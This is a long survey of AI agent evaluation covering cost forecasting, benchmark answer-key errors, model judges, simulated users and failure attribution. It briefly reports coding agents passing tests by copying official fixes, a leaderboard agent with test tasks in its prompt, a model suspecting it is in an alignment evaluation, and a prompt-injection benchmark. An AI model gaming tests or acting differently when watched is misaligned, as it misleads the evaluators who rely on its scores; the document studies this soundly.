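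All five models were too optimistic in all four settings. When their cost intervals missed the true value, the intervals were more often too low than too high. The models were also late to predict failure. In failed runs that had used 60% of their budget, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70% of the time, and this figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A model that was better at a task wasn't necessarily better at forecasting its cost. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more Search-R1 questions than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its intervals contained the true cost less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

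Lin and colleagues then calculated that having the harness stop each run at the first "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of failed-run tokens saved.

| Model | All settings | Warehouse | SWE-bench | Sokoban | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1 | 90.9 | 19.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
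| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7 | 70.5 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 74.3 | 45.2 | 27.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8 | 85.4 | 7.0 | 12.8 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 3.5 |

The largest savings come from Warehouse, which is also the least natural test because the researchers chose its cash targets and limits after the runs had finished, so that half would fail. GPT-5.2 also gave many false alarms there, wrongly answering "impossible" 176 times. Each run had at most 11 forecasts, so these answers came from at least 16 of the 64 runs that met their targets. Stopping early would therefore have lost at least a quarter of the successes. The loss of 1.6 to 4.2 points is an average over all four settings, which obscures the loss in Warehouse.

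The SWE-bench results are more encouraging, because none of the models raised a false alarm in 512 sampled forecasts. But each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs, and the sample left out many turns at which a live harness could have stopped a successful run.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained on correct examples to judge whether a Sokoban run could still succeed, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the amount was harder. Even after further training with rewards, only 47% of the model's intervals contained the true value.

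### Telling a failing run from a hard task

A forecast of failure may reflect the task's difficulty and contain no information about the current run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two Django tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A forecaster who gives every run of the easier task a 90% chance of success and every run of the harder one a 10% chance gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task the AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same forecast.

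This matters for most published results, because almost all the pairs of runs that an ordinary AUROC compares come from different tasks or models. In a set of 80,036 coding runs, a forecaster that used only the same model's failure rate on the same task in its other runs had an AUROC of 0.945. Many monitors that read the run as it happens score between 0.85 and 0.94.

When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In the 80,036 runs, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. In 67,074 runs by a different agent, it stayed at about 0.50.

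They also replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to see which policy solved the most tasks. Stopping runs early helped only if the monitor's AUROC within a task was at least 0.84 to 0.93. Using forecasts to choose which tasks to attempt worked better than using them to stop runs. A false alarm loses a success and wastes the tokens already spent on it. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) likewise warns that intervening rescues some runs but disrupts others that would have passed.

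Early stopping is easier to justify in testing than in actual use, because a tester may need only the likely result. Stopping a run that is about to succeed doesn't help a user, who needs the finished work. *EarlyEval* (2026) presents a system that stops a benchmark run once either success or failure looks sufficiently certain. *Divergent Paths* (2026) takes a similar approach. On a customer-service benchmark, its predictor stopped 45% of runs early, predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps.

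### Predicting success from the task and the agent

An outside predictor can estimate an agent's chance of success without running it. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives every test-taker an ability and every problem a difficulty:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))
```

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the agent's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. Statisticians estimate ability and difficulty from a table of which agents solved which tasks, so the basic method can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried.

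In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate the difficulty of a new task from its description, the project's code, the tests and the official solution. One language model grades this material on criteria such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires, and another converts it into a list of numbers. A linear formula combines the grades and the numbers into a difficulty score. They also split an agent's ability into two parts that are added together, one for the model and one for the harness. If the model contributes 1.5 and the harness 0.5, the agent has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 3.

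The table gives the AUROC of these predictions on coding benchmarks. For new tasks, the baseline is the agent's average success rate; for new agents, the task's; and for new benchmarks, the model's.

| New to the predictor | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 |
| Tasks | GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 |
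| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 |
| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 |
| Agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 |

Each "new" agent is a new combination of a model and a harness that both appear in the earlier results. The method can't rate an agent if either part is missing from those results. The best predictions for new tasks also use the official solution, which benchmark designers have but which isn't available for an unsolved bug. With the problem description alone, the AUROC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.786.

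Difficulty estimated this way is a single number that doesn't explain what makes a task hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate each question on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and complications such as how unusual the question is. Most ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rating instructions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

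The researchers then measured 15 language models on the same scales. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second scale demands 4 and the model's ability there is only 2. To make actual predictions, they trained a separate program on the demand ratings and each model's past results. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked directly from the text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested language models answering questions, so the scales may miss difficulties that arise only when an agent uses tools, such as recovering from a failed command.

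### Acting on a forecast

With a calibrated forecast, a company can decide when to hand a request to a person. Suppose a failed booking costs $40 and a person can handle the request for $5. The agent should take the request only if its chance of failure is below 12.5%. If an agent states 95% confidence but succeeds 70% of the time, the company will let it proceed and lose an average of $12 per request.

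A forecast that only ranks tasks correctly is still useful for deciding which results to check first or which tasks to send to a stronger model. For research questions, Li and colleagues recommend restarting the agent when its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, this gave more accurate answers than having the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the run. Flagging runs with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Since 62% of all runs failed, roughly a third of the answers that passed this check would still have been wrong. An application where wrong answers must be rare would need a stricter threshold or another check.

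Forecasts become less accurate when the tasks change. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC of Ge and colleagues' predictions fell from 0.763 to 0.674 when the predictor was trained only on other benchmarks. In BAGEN, models trained to forecast budgets in one setting kept only 17% to 36% of their score in another. METR's time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks.

A correction to an agent's confidence estimates can become wrong when the underlying model is updated. If a company has learned to treat its agent's estimate of a 73% chance of success as 35%, and an update doubles the agent's success rate, the company will send many requests elsewhere that the agent could have handled. If the update only makes the agent more confident, the company will trust it too much.

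New results can improve a forecast of an agent's success, and a few well-chosen tasks can provide much of the information. The most informative tasks are those the agent has about a 50% chance of solving, since the result on a very easy or very hard task is nearly certain in advance. For a new combination of a familiar model and a familiar harness, Ge and colleagues' initial estimate of ability was about as accurate as one based on testing the agent on ten random tasks.

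## Errors in the tests themselves

Repeated runs reduce the random noise in an agent's score, but not the bias caused by mistakes in the test. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that does the task correctly is marked as failing on every run, and more runs only make that wrong result look more certain.

### One task and five places for an error

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only if the customer does one or the other, so the agent should confirm the facts and change nothing. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that the original answer key required the agent to send the customer a $150 certificate. Because τ-bench grades the final database, an agent could pass this task only by breaking the policy.

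The same task could go wrong at other points too. Only the grader's error in this table is real.

| Part of the test | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's script doesn't mention whether to cancel | The right answer depends on what the simulated customer decides |
| Environment | The booking lookup times out | The agent can't confirm the delay |
| Simulated user | The customer asks to cancel, against the script | A certificate becomes legitimate, but a correct key still has none |
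| Grader | The key contains a forbidden certificate | An agent that follows the policy always fails |
| Reported score | The average counts the failure as the agent's mistake | The agent looks less able than it is, and overconfident if it was sure of its answer |

### The airline audit

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every τ-bench task by hand and corrected 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys required the agent to charge for bags that should have been free, book the wrong passengers, or cancel a flight before the customer had chosen which one to cancel. Three keys contained no actions, although the customers needed a cancellation, new dates and a new booking. Agents therefore failed those three tasks if they did the work and passed if they did nothing.

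The instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks also left out details that the agent needed. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the benchmark accepts only one of them.

Not all 24 errors would make a correct agent fail. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped airline scores at roughly 70%, whereas the cap would be 52% if every faulty task were impossible to pass. One of their fixes only removes some searches and a calculation from the answer key, and these steps don't affect the final database.

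At least one correction looks doubtful. The new key for task 24 requires the agent to cancel a booking because the customer claims that someone approved the cancellation by phone. But according to the audit's description of the policy elsewhere, an agent may cancel only after confirming that the booking is eligible. The original key, which didn't include a cancellation, may therefore have been right.

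The corrections changed the ranking of the three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested. The table gives the percentage of airline tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 |

GPT-5 went from last to first. The corrected version also gives the simulated customer more detailed instructions, so some of the improvement may come from clearer requests.

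Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 tasks instead of correcting them. Their dashboard has a page for each version, *τ-bench (airline, original)* and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and each page lists 13 agents. The averages across those agents are:

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Calibration (1 − ECE) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.55 | 0.56 |
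| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |

If both pages cover the same agents, those agents passed about 25% of the removed tasks, which helps explain the change in calibration. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on every task and passes 80% of the clean tasks but 25% of the removed ones. Its overall accuracy is 54%, so it looks 26 points overconfident, even though its confidence matched its pass rate on the clean tasks.

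Removing any set of hard tasks would also raise accuracy and make overconfident agents look better calibrated, so the higher scores don't prove that the removed tasks were faulty. The answer keys are better evidence, because anyone can compare them with the policy. Average consistency didn't change, so wrong keys don't explain why agents get different results from run to run.

### Audits of other benchmarks

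In 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers avoid such faults. It covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A task is valid if solving it requires the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and an agent with that ability can solve it. An outcome is valid if the grader passes the work only when the agent has solved the task. The request to pay with "the credit card" is a problem of task validity, and the empty answer keys are a problem of outcome validity.

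Experts applied the checklist by hand to a fixed set of benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) instead used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. In the 23 benchmarks that test agents and tool use, it reported major faults in 20.6% of tasks and only minor faults in another 20.3%.

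The audit sorts faults into three types, and the paper illustrates each with an example:

- The instruction asks for sorted records, but the test accepts only one particular order that the instruction never mentions.
- The agent must inspect a project's history with `git log`, but the environment doesn't include git.
- The grader rejects a correct program because its output lacks a line break at the end.

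The auditing agent makes mistakes too. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and judged 91% at least partly right. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 problems for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be lower or higher than 25.7%.

Leaving out the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of models. A gap of a few points between two models on a leaderboard may therefore depend on which faulty tasks the benchmark contains.

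Human reviewers can also miss faults. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes coding tasks that annotators approved even though the tests required an exact error message that the task description didn't include. Other approved descriptions put essential information behind a web link, which a model without internet access can't open.

Two simple checks catch many errors before any agent runs. The benchmark's reference solution should pass, and doing nothing should fail. *Veritas* (2026) reports both checks on 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In the researchers' setup, the reference solution failed the tests on 22 tasks, the tests produced no pass-or-fail result on another 10, and one environment couldn't be built. Doing nothing failed on all the remaining 33 tasks.

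Even a grader that only runs code can be noisy. When researchers checked 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, repeating the tests changed the verdict on two of them.

Later versions of a benchmark may fix its faults, but people still quote scores from the older versions. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, the 2026 successor τ³-bench includes more than 75 task fixes, and the original τ-bench repository now carries a warning that its tasks are not updated. Two scores labeled "τ-bench airline" may therefore be based on different answer keys.

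### The machine and the provider

The 22 reference solutions that failed in *Veritas* presumably worked for the people who wrote them, which suggests that a test's result can depend heavily on where it runs. Without this check, an agent tested in the same setup would probably have failed a third of the tasks, however good it was.

A slow machine can cause timeouts, and if memory runs out, the operating system may kill a program that is working correctly. If every run uses the same machine, these failures recur and look like a stable weakness of the agent. If a developer tests one agent on a small server and another on a large one, the difference in their scores may come from the servers.

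A hosted model's score depends partly on the provider that runs it. OpenRouter continuously runs the airline tasks of τ²-bench on the same servers that handle its customers' requests, keeping the policy, simulated customer, step budget and grading fixed. It describes each score as reflecting both the model and the provider, and uses the results to decide where to send requests that involve tools.

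### When a model is the judge

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, so developers have a language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. The score then has two sources of noise, because the agent may act differently on each run and the judging model may grade the same transcript differently each time.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two tests of how much success rates vary on *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark of 258 tasks in which agents must use information from images to operate simulated apps. In one test, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the same transcripts three times. In the other, the agents repeated all the tasks three times. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate in percentage points.

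| Agent's model | Same transcripts, judged again | Whole runs repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Repeating a whole run includes judging it again, so the variance in the last column should be the sum of the agent's variance and the judge's. For GPT-5.4, subtracting the judge's variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for the agent alone, slightly less than the judge's. For Kimi, the same calculation gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repetitions are too few to separate the two sources reliably, but the judge evidently contributed a substantial part of the noise.

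The judge's bias was much larger than its noise. Three experts graded 100 transcripts and passed 44 by majority vote. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 34. It wrongly passed 2 of the 56 transcripts the experts failed and wrongly failed 12 of the 44 they passed. Other judges with the same instructions passed between 28 (GPT-5.4) and 51 (Qwen3.5-397B). Rerunning any one of these judges would not show that it was too strict or too lenient.

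These error rates allow a rough correction:

```
judged pass rate = 0.727 × true rate + 0.036 × (1 − true rate)
```

The best agent in the study, built on Claude Opus 4.5, had a judged pass rate of 48.8%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimated true rate of about 65%. This correction is uncertain because it relies on only 100 transcripts and assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all agents. But it casts doubt on one of the paper's main conclusions, that even the strongest model completes fewer than half of the tasks. The same agent scored 53.5% and 58.5% with two other judges, and Ma and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound.

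The choice of judge mattered much less for ranking the agents. Three judges from different companies put them in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. The Qwen judge seemed to favor Qwen agents, scoring them 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher.

Checking the final state with a program avoids these problems but can miss others. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on how closely the final data matched the expected data (0.865 against 0.848), but the judge, which also checked for side effects and missed instructions, passed it less often (41.5% against 48.8%).

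### Simulated users

A simulated user can omit part of its request, contradict itself or reveal something too early, and any resulting failure counts against the agent. A human annotator found that the simulated user had failed in 10 of the same 100 transcripts. An automatic judge of the user's behavior flagged only 4 of those 10 and wrongly flagged 17 others.

Ma and colleagues recalculated the scores without the tasks this judge had flagged. The ranking stayed much the same, although GPT-5.4's score at high effort rose from 41.5% to 45.8%. Excluding the flagged tasks doesn't remove the full effect of the failures, because the judge misses more than half of them.

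Agents with higher success rates also had better-behaved simulated users, with a correlation of 0.81. The researchers conclude that weak agents confuse the user, for instance by ignoring its questions. But the correlation alone doesn't show which causes which, since a user that withholds information can also make an agent fail.

All of these checks test whether the simulated user followed its script and sounded natural, but not whether real customers behave the same way. A simulated user may be unusually patient, answer every question clearly, and never leave halfway through. An agent that depends on this cooperation could do well in every rerun but badly with real customers. Before relying on a simulated score, a company should compare it with results from a sample of its own customers' conversations.

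### Why someone has to read the transcripts

A test result doesn't show why an agent passed or failed. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that many failures are visible only in the record of the agent's steps, and that a failed test may reflect a real defect, random sampling, the environment or a combination of these. An agent that misunderstands a bug scores zero, but so does one that fails because its environment doesn't have git, or because the harness delivers its patch in a format that the scoring program can't apply.

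Logs of successful runs need to be read too. Coding agents have passed tests by copying official fixes from a project's history, and answers can also leak through the harness. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

Reading transcripts also improves audits. When Wang and colleagues gave their auditing agent the records of earlier runs as well as the task files, it reported major faults in a larger share of tasks, with an average increase of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. Few teams can read every transcript, but rerunning tasks helps them decide which to read first. A task that several strong agents fail every time is either very hard or faulty, and reading a few transcripts will often show which. It is also worth checking the transcript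 when an agent easily solves a task that other agents find hard.

### Awareness of being tested

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example when it has an opportunity to break a rule.

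Good behavior in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior in ordinary use. But the figure doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior. It also doesn't show that the model can tell a test from real work, which depends on how often it has the same suspicion during real work. Since the figure comes from alignment tests, it can't be applied directly to scores for coding or booking flights.

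### What a report should disclose

Besides the model, the harness and the uncertainty from a limited number of runs and tasks, a report of an agent's score should disclose:

- the exact version of the benchmark, and any tasks that the testers removed or corrected, with reasons
- whether the reference solution passed and doing nothing failed in the testers' own setup
- the processor, memory, time limits and internet access available to the agent, and the provider of a hosted model
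- how the score counts crashes, timeouts and provider errors, and how many there were
- the model and instructions behind any simulated user, and how often it departed from its script
- the model and instructions behind any judge, and its rates of false passes and false failures against human grades
- how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and what they found
- any signs that the agent had seen the answers or suspected a test
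- the transcripts themselves, or the reason for withholding them

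## Finding out why a run failed

A programmer debugging ordinary software usually runs the program again with the same input, watches it fail again, and looks at the line where it stopped. An agent may succeed on the second run, and the first run probably didn't stop at the mistake. Huo and colleagues describe runs in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it.

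Failures may also become harder to reproduce as agents improve. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested agents in a simulated back office of an online shop. They called a failure systematic if the agent failed the same task in at least two of three attempts. Qwen 3.8 Flash produced only three systematic failures in 210 initial attempts at 70 tasks. When the researchers restarted those three runs partway through, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. On just 20 of those tasks, a weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had produced 21 failures that did recur reliably.

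### What to record

To reconstruct a run, a developer needs a record of everything that could have affected it:

- the exact context of each model call, including any summary that replaced earlier history
- the model version, the provider, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the version of the harness
- every tool call with its arguments and full result, including error messages
- the time of each event, including retries and timeouts
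- the state of the files, databases and other systems that the agent could change, saved at several points
- the state of any random number generator that the environment uses

Logs are often incomplete. The first versions of the factory-weld harness recorded each tool call and its arguments but not the value it returned, so Ajenifujah and colleagues had to run the tasks again with fuller logs before they could trace the failures. Open-source tools such as Langfuse save model calls, tool calls and delays in a searchable form, but the developer usually has to save the state of the environment separately.

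### Replaying a run and restarting it

With a complete record, a harness can replay a run by feeding back the recorded outputs instead of calling the model and the tools. A developer can then stop at any step and inspect the model's input. Replay can't show whether a different action would have helped, because every later output is fixed.

Testing a possible cause requires restarting the run from a chosen step. The developer restores the environment to its state at that step, gives the model the context it had then, and samples several new continuations, since a single one may succeed by luck.

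In one of Canale and Soulis's tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It made its last refund at step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The automatic check rejected only the email, as missing or incomplete. The researchers restarted the run at several points, five times each:

| Where the agent took over | Successes |
|---|---|
| After the last refund, so that it wrote a new email | 3 of 5 |
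| After the original email | 1 of 5 |
| After a corrected email written by another model | 5 of 5 |

The email looks responsible, because the success rate was 60% from just before it and 20% from just after it. The standard error of a difference between two success rates is:

```
standard error = √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )
```

With five continuations each, the standard error is 28 points, so the 40-point difference could easily be chance. If the email had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time. With 20 continuations each and the same success rates, the standard error would be 14 points, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 12 to 68 points.

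The corrected emails are better evidence. Nine models each proposed one, and the agent succeeded in 43 of 45 continuations from the corrected emails, compared with 1 of 5 from the original.

Comparing restarts before and after a step can miss a mistake that the agent makes consistently. If it wrote the same faulty email every time, both success rates would be zero, and only replacing the email would reveal the problem. A restarted agent may also succeed without any help, so Canale and Soulis subtract the success rate of a "placebo" from the replacement's success rate. In the placebo, the agent's original action runs at the same step before the agent continues. When they restarted 62 failed runs at random steps with the original action in place, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, even a worthless diagnosis would have received credit for these successes.

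Someone who tests every step of a long run also has to allow for false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 44 harmless steps would flag about two of them by chance.

### When the environment can't be restored

Restarting is dangerous if the agent's earlier actions still have effects. An agent restarted from a point before it emailed a customer will send a second email, even though the customer has already received the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) demonstrated the problem by stopping a program after it had requested a merge from a code host but before it had recorded the result. On restart, the program requested the merge again and reported success. A second version recorded what it was about to do before acting, so on restart it stopped and asked a person to check what had happened.

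Developers can avoid repeating real actions by restarting the agent in a copy of the environment. Recorded tool results are a poor substitute because they cover only the calls the agent made the first time, so if the restarted agent searches for something new, there is no recorded result to return.

A restored copy of an environment can behave differently from the original even when their saved data are identical byte for byte. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each state and ran a fixed script of actions without a language model. Although the saved data matched, 9 of the 24 restored copies diverged from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't included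 the environment's position in its random number sequence, which determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position as well removed every divergence.

Five copies of the same state all matched, so comparing them with each other wouldn't have revealed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found it by comparing the copies with the original run, and they recommend that researchers report this comparison before drawing conclusions from restarts. The divergence never changed the final grade in their test, because the script retried failed calls, but a real agent might change its plan after an unexpected failure.

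A developer who can't restore the environment can still test a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes keeping the recorded steps fixed, editing only the context at one point, and comparing the model's next actions with and without the edit. This could show that the agent chose the wrong tool because a summary left out a fact, but not whether the run would have succeeded if the fact had been included.

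### Sorting failures into types

Many studies explain failures by sorting them into types. People read failed runs and name the recurring problems, and a language model then applies those labels to more runs. MAST (2025), a well-known example for systems of several agents, has 14 types of failure derived from 150 runs. Huo and colleagues report that the catalogue now covers more than 1,600 runs and treats poor coordination and poor system design as no less harmful than errors by individual models.

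Developers can use such a catalogue to see what to look for, but labelling a failure in a run doesn't show that it caused the run to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the MAST study found that failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs.

Label counts can also reflect the choice of tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to make agents act unsafely. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service. This doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous, because about 85% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and behavior, they found no clear difference in success between attacks through services and attacks through local files.

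The November 2026 catalogue for manufacturing agents uses stricter rules. For every failed run, Ajenifujah and colleagues checked the log to see which values the agent had obtained. If the agent never obtained the value that decided the answer, they classified the failure as "incomplete coverage". If it had all the decisive values but gave the wrong answer, they classified it as "aggregation". Invalid calls counted as "tool use", and a fourth category covered tools that returned wrong values. In 72 attempts there were 10 coverage failures, 4 aggregation failures, 1 tool-use failure and none from faulty tools.

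These categories still separated failures that shared a mechanism. In nine of the 15 failures, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading any values and then named the first weld on the list. The tools kept only the last weld loaded, so the agent's next readings were for that weld. Five of the nine counted as coverage failures because the agent never obtained the decisive value. The other four counted as aggregation failures because it had obtained that value but still named the first weld. A developer who started from the category totals might have worked on two problems instead of one.

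### How well models find the responsible step

Reading long runs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. TRAIL (2025) also tested whether models could find errors in recorded runs. Early results were poor, and *AgenTracer* reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%.

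*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a large recent test on natural failures. It contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps each, from coding, command-line, travel-planning, service and web tasks. The correct answer is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. Half of these steps came at least 48 steps before the end of the run. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, five existing methods found the exact step in 2.8% to 13.2% of runs, compared with 30% to 36% on Who&When.

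A new method in the paper raised the figure to 24.1%. It summarizes the run in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. The table compares this method with reading the whole run in one prompt, on a smaller set of 200 runs, and shows the percentage of runs in which the model found the exact step.

| Model | One prompt | New method |
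|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.5 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5 | 13.5 |

People also find the task hard. When two annotators independently labeled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements, but a careful reader would evidently still miss many of the official answers, so the models' scores are not as poor as they look.

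Benchmarks with artificial errors have clearer labels, but the wording of a step can reveal that it contains the error. *Who&When Pro* provides 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying part of a successful run and then injecting an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program on the reasoning text from two of the benchmark's agent systems. The program was given each step alone, without the task or the other steps, and still found the faulty step in 100% of runs from the first system and 95% from the second. GPT-4.1 found it in only 58.8% of runs from the first system.

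In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped after the injected error. Models fine-tuned on its labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. The fine-tuned models had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which wouldn't help a developer diagnose a natural failure.

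A method that uses only a step's position can also score well. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks. These agents often failed by leaving something out, so the labeled step was usually the one where they gave up.

Canale and Soulis test a diagnosis by checking whether acting on it fixes the run, so they don't need labels. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action, and the original agent then continues from that step five times. On 62 systematic failures, replacements by 13 models raised the success rate by 32 to 51 points over the placebo. Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, but no difference between two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step cut its gain from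 45 points to 28, so guessing the step from its position doesn't work well here.

### Whether one step is to blame

Most of these methods assume that each failure has one decisive step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judging model to identify the "SINGLE critical step", and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes long runs in which "only one early decision" introduces the fatal error.

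*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having three experts mark every step they considered responsible in 289 failed runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of the right approach, such as whether the agent should have searched the web before writing code. But disagreement doesn't prove that a failure has several causes, since some of the experts may be wrong.

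Restarts provide more direct evidence that many failures have more than one point at which a single change can save the run. The late-delivery run could be repaired at step 43 by sending a better email. It could also be repaired at step 34, where making the agent look up a particular order led to success in three of five continuations, compared with none when it kept its original action. Across all 62 failures, replacing the action at the step that most other models chose gained 48 points on average, and replacing it at other steps gained 31.

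Other failures may need more than one correction. Suppose an agent books a flight with both the wrong date and the wrong number of bags. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a failed booking, so a test that changes one step at a time would blame neither. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for such cases, averaging the effect of each correction over every possible order of corrections. In this example, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success, so each mistake gets half the blame. The paper validated the method only on artificial examples. In Canale and Soulis's data, five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

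The assumption that a failed run has one decisive step is therefore false as a general rule, though it may hold for many runs. An operator who wants to rescue a run needs only one step where a correction would work, but a developer who wants to prevent similar failures needs to know what led to the first mistake. A list of contributing steps, like those annotators compiled for each run in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), helps the developer more than a single label.

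### Searching many transcripts

After diagnosing one failure, a developer will want to know how often it happens in other runs. A text search can find an exact error message but not a behavior such as "the agent ignored a correction from the customer". Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, uses language models to search and group transcripts by such descriptions.

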